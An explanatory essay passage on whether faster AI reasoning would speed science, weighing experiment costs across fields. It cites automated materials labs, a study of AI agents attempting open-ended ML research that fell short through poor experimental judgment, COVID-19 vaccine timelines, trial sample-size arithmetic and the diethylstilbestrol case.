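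Researchers have measured savings from this approach in automated laboratories. In 2020 Gilad Kusne and colleagues reported using CAMEO, an AI system that controlled X-ray measurements, to search for a better material for optical memory. It found the best of 177 alloys in 19 rounds of measurement, which took about 10 hours, compared with an estimated 90 hours to measure all of them. In a 2025 review of such laboratories, Adedire Adesiji, Keith Brown and colleagues found a median sixfold reduction in the number of experiments needed to reach a given goal.

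These studies often compare their methods with random choice or with testing everything. An experienced scientist would usually do better than that, so the methods probably save less over good human practice. In 2004 Ross King and colleagues compared several ways of choosing experiments on yeast genes. Their robot's method cost about a hundredth as much as random choice and a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, but it was only about as good as human choices. The systems in these studies also searched among options that people had defined. The studies are good evidence that careful selection can replace many experiments, but they don't show how much a far better reasoner would save.

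### What a test costs in different fields

| Field | Typical test | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Software and machine learning | Run a program | Seconds to weeks |
| Materials science | Make and measure a sample | Hours to weeks |
| Medicine | Treat patients and follow them | Months to decades |
| Particle physics | Build and run a new accelerator | Decades |

Meyer's *AI accelerating scientific discovery* contrasts Berkeley's robotic A-Lab, which spent 17 days on 58 materials, with Kosmos, which can attempt an analysis 200 times in half a day. With faster reasoning, A-Lab's next recipe could be planned sooner, but the furnace would take just as long.

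Tomašev and colleagues point out that reading a human genome has become thousands of times cheaper, while the cost of developing a new drug, adjusted for inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years. They expect AI to speed up science very unevenly, with the fastest progress in fields where a computer can check the results.

### When the experiment is a computation

Machine learning should therefore be one of the easiest sciences to automate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar inputs. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and access to processors for experiments. The original authors then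 reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

The agents read the literature, fixed broken software and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for a fault in the surrounding program, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had sensible ideas but gave up on them too quickly, after tests too small to rule out a real effect. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. In the other project, the agent tried six measures of its own design, found that none helped, and drew a much broader negative conclusion. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach, and both finished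 with more than half of their credit unspent.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. However, Kirgis and colleagues saw almost all of the same problems when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different program for running the agent. They plan to test newer models.

These failures came from poor judgment about which experiments to run and what the results meant. Slow experiments were not the cause, since the agents could have run many more. This supports the view that better reasoning would get much more out of the same experiments, at least in this field, and it shows that making experiments easy to run is not enough.

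### When the experiment takes years

Medicine is at the other extreme. Moderna settled the genetic sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Designing it instantly would have saved two days, although decades of earlier research had made that speed possible. Most of the remaining time went on manufacturing and testing, including months of waiting for enough volunteers to catch the virus.

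Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The arithmetic supports him, because weaker effects take more patients to detect. Suppose 20% of patients die without treatment, and researchers want a 90% chance of detecting a drug's benefit at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 260 patients in each group if the drug cuts deaths to 10%, but about 33,000 if it cuts them only to 19%. An AI system that found much stronger drugs could therefore make trials far smaller.

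Better reasoning could not make a ten-year effect appear in one year. Amodei hopes for reliable *biomarkers* of ageing, measurements that would show early whether a treatment is slowing ageing. Researchers may be able to look for them in stored blood samples from people whose later health is already known. But a biomarker that predicts health in untreated people may not predict the effect of a new drug, as happened with HDL cholesterol in trials of drugs that raise it.

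From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who developed it between the ages of 15 and 22. Even a perfect study of the daughters would have needed about 15 years to find those cases. But a trial published in 1953 had already found that the drug did not prevent miscarriages. Doctors could have stopped prescribing it because of that result, 18 years before the link to cancer was found.
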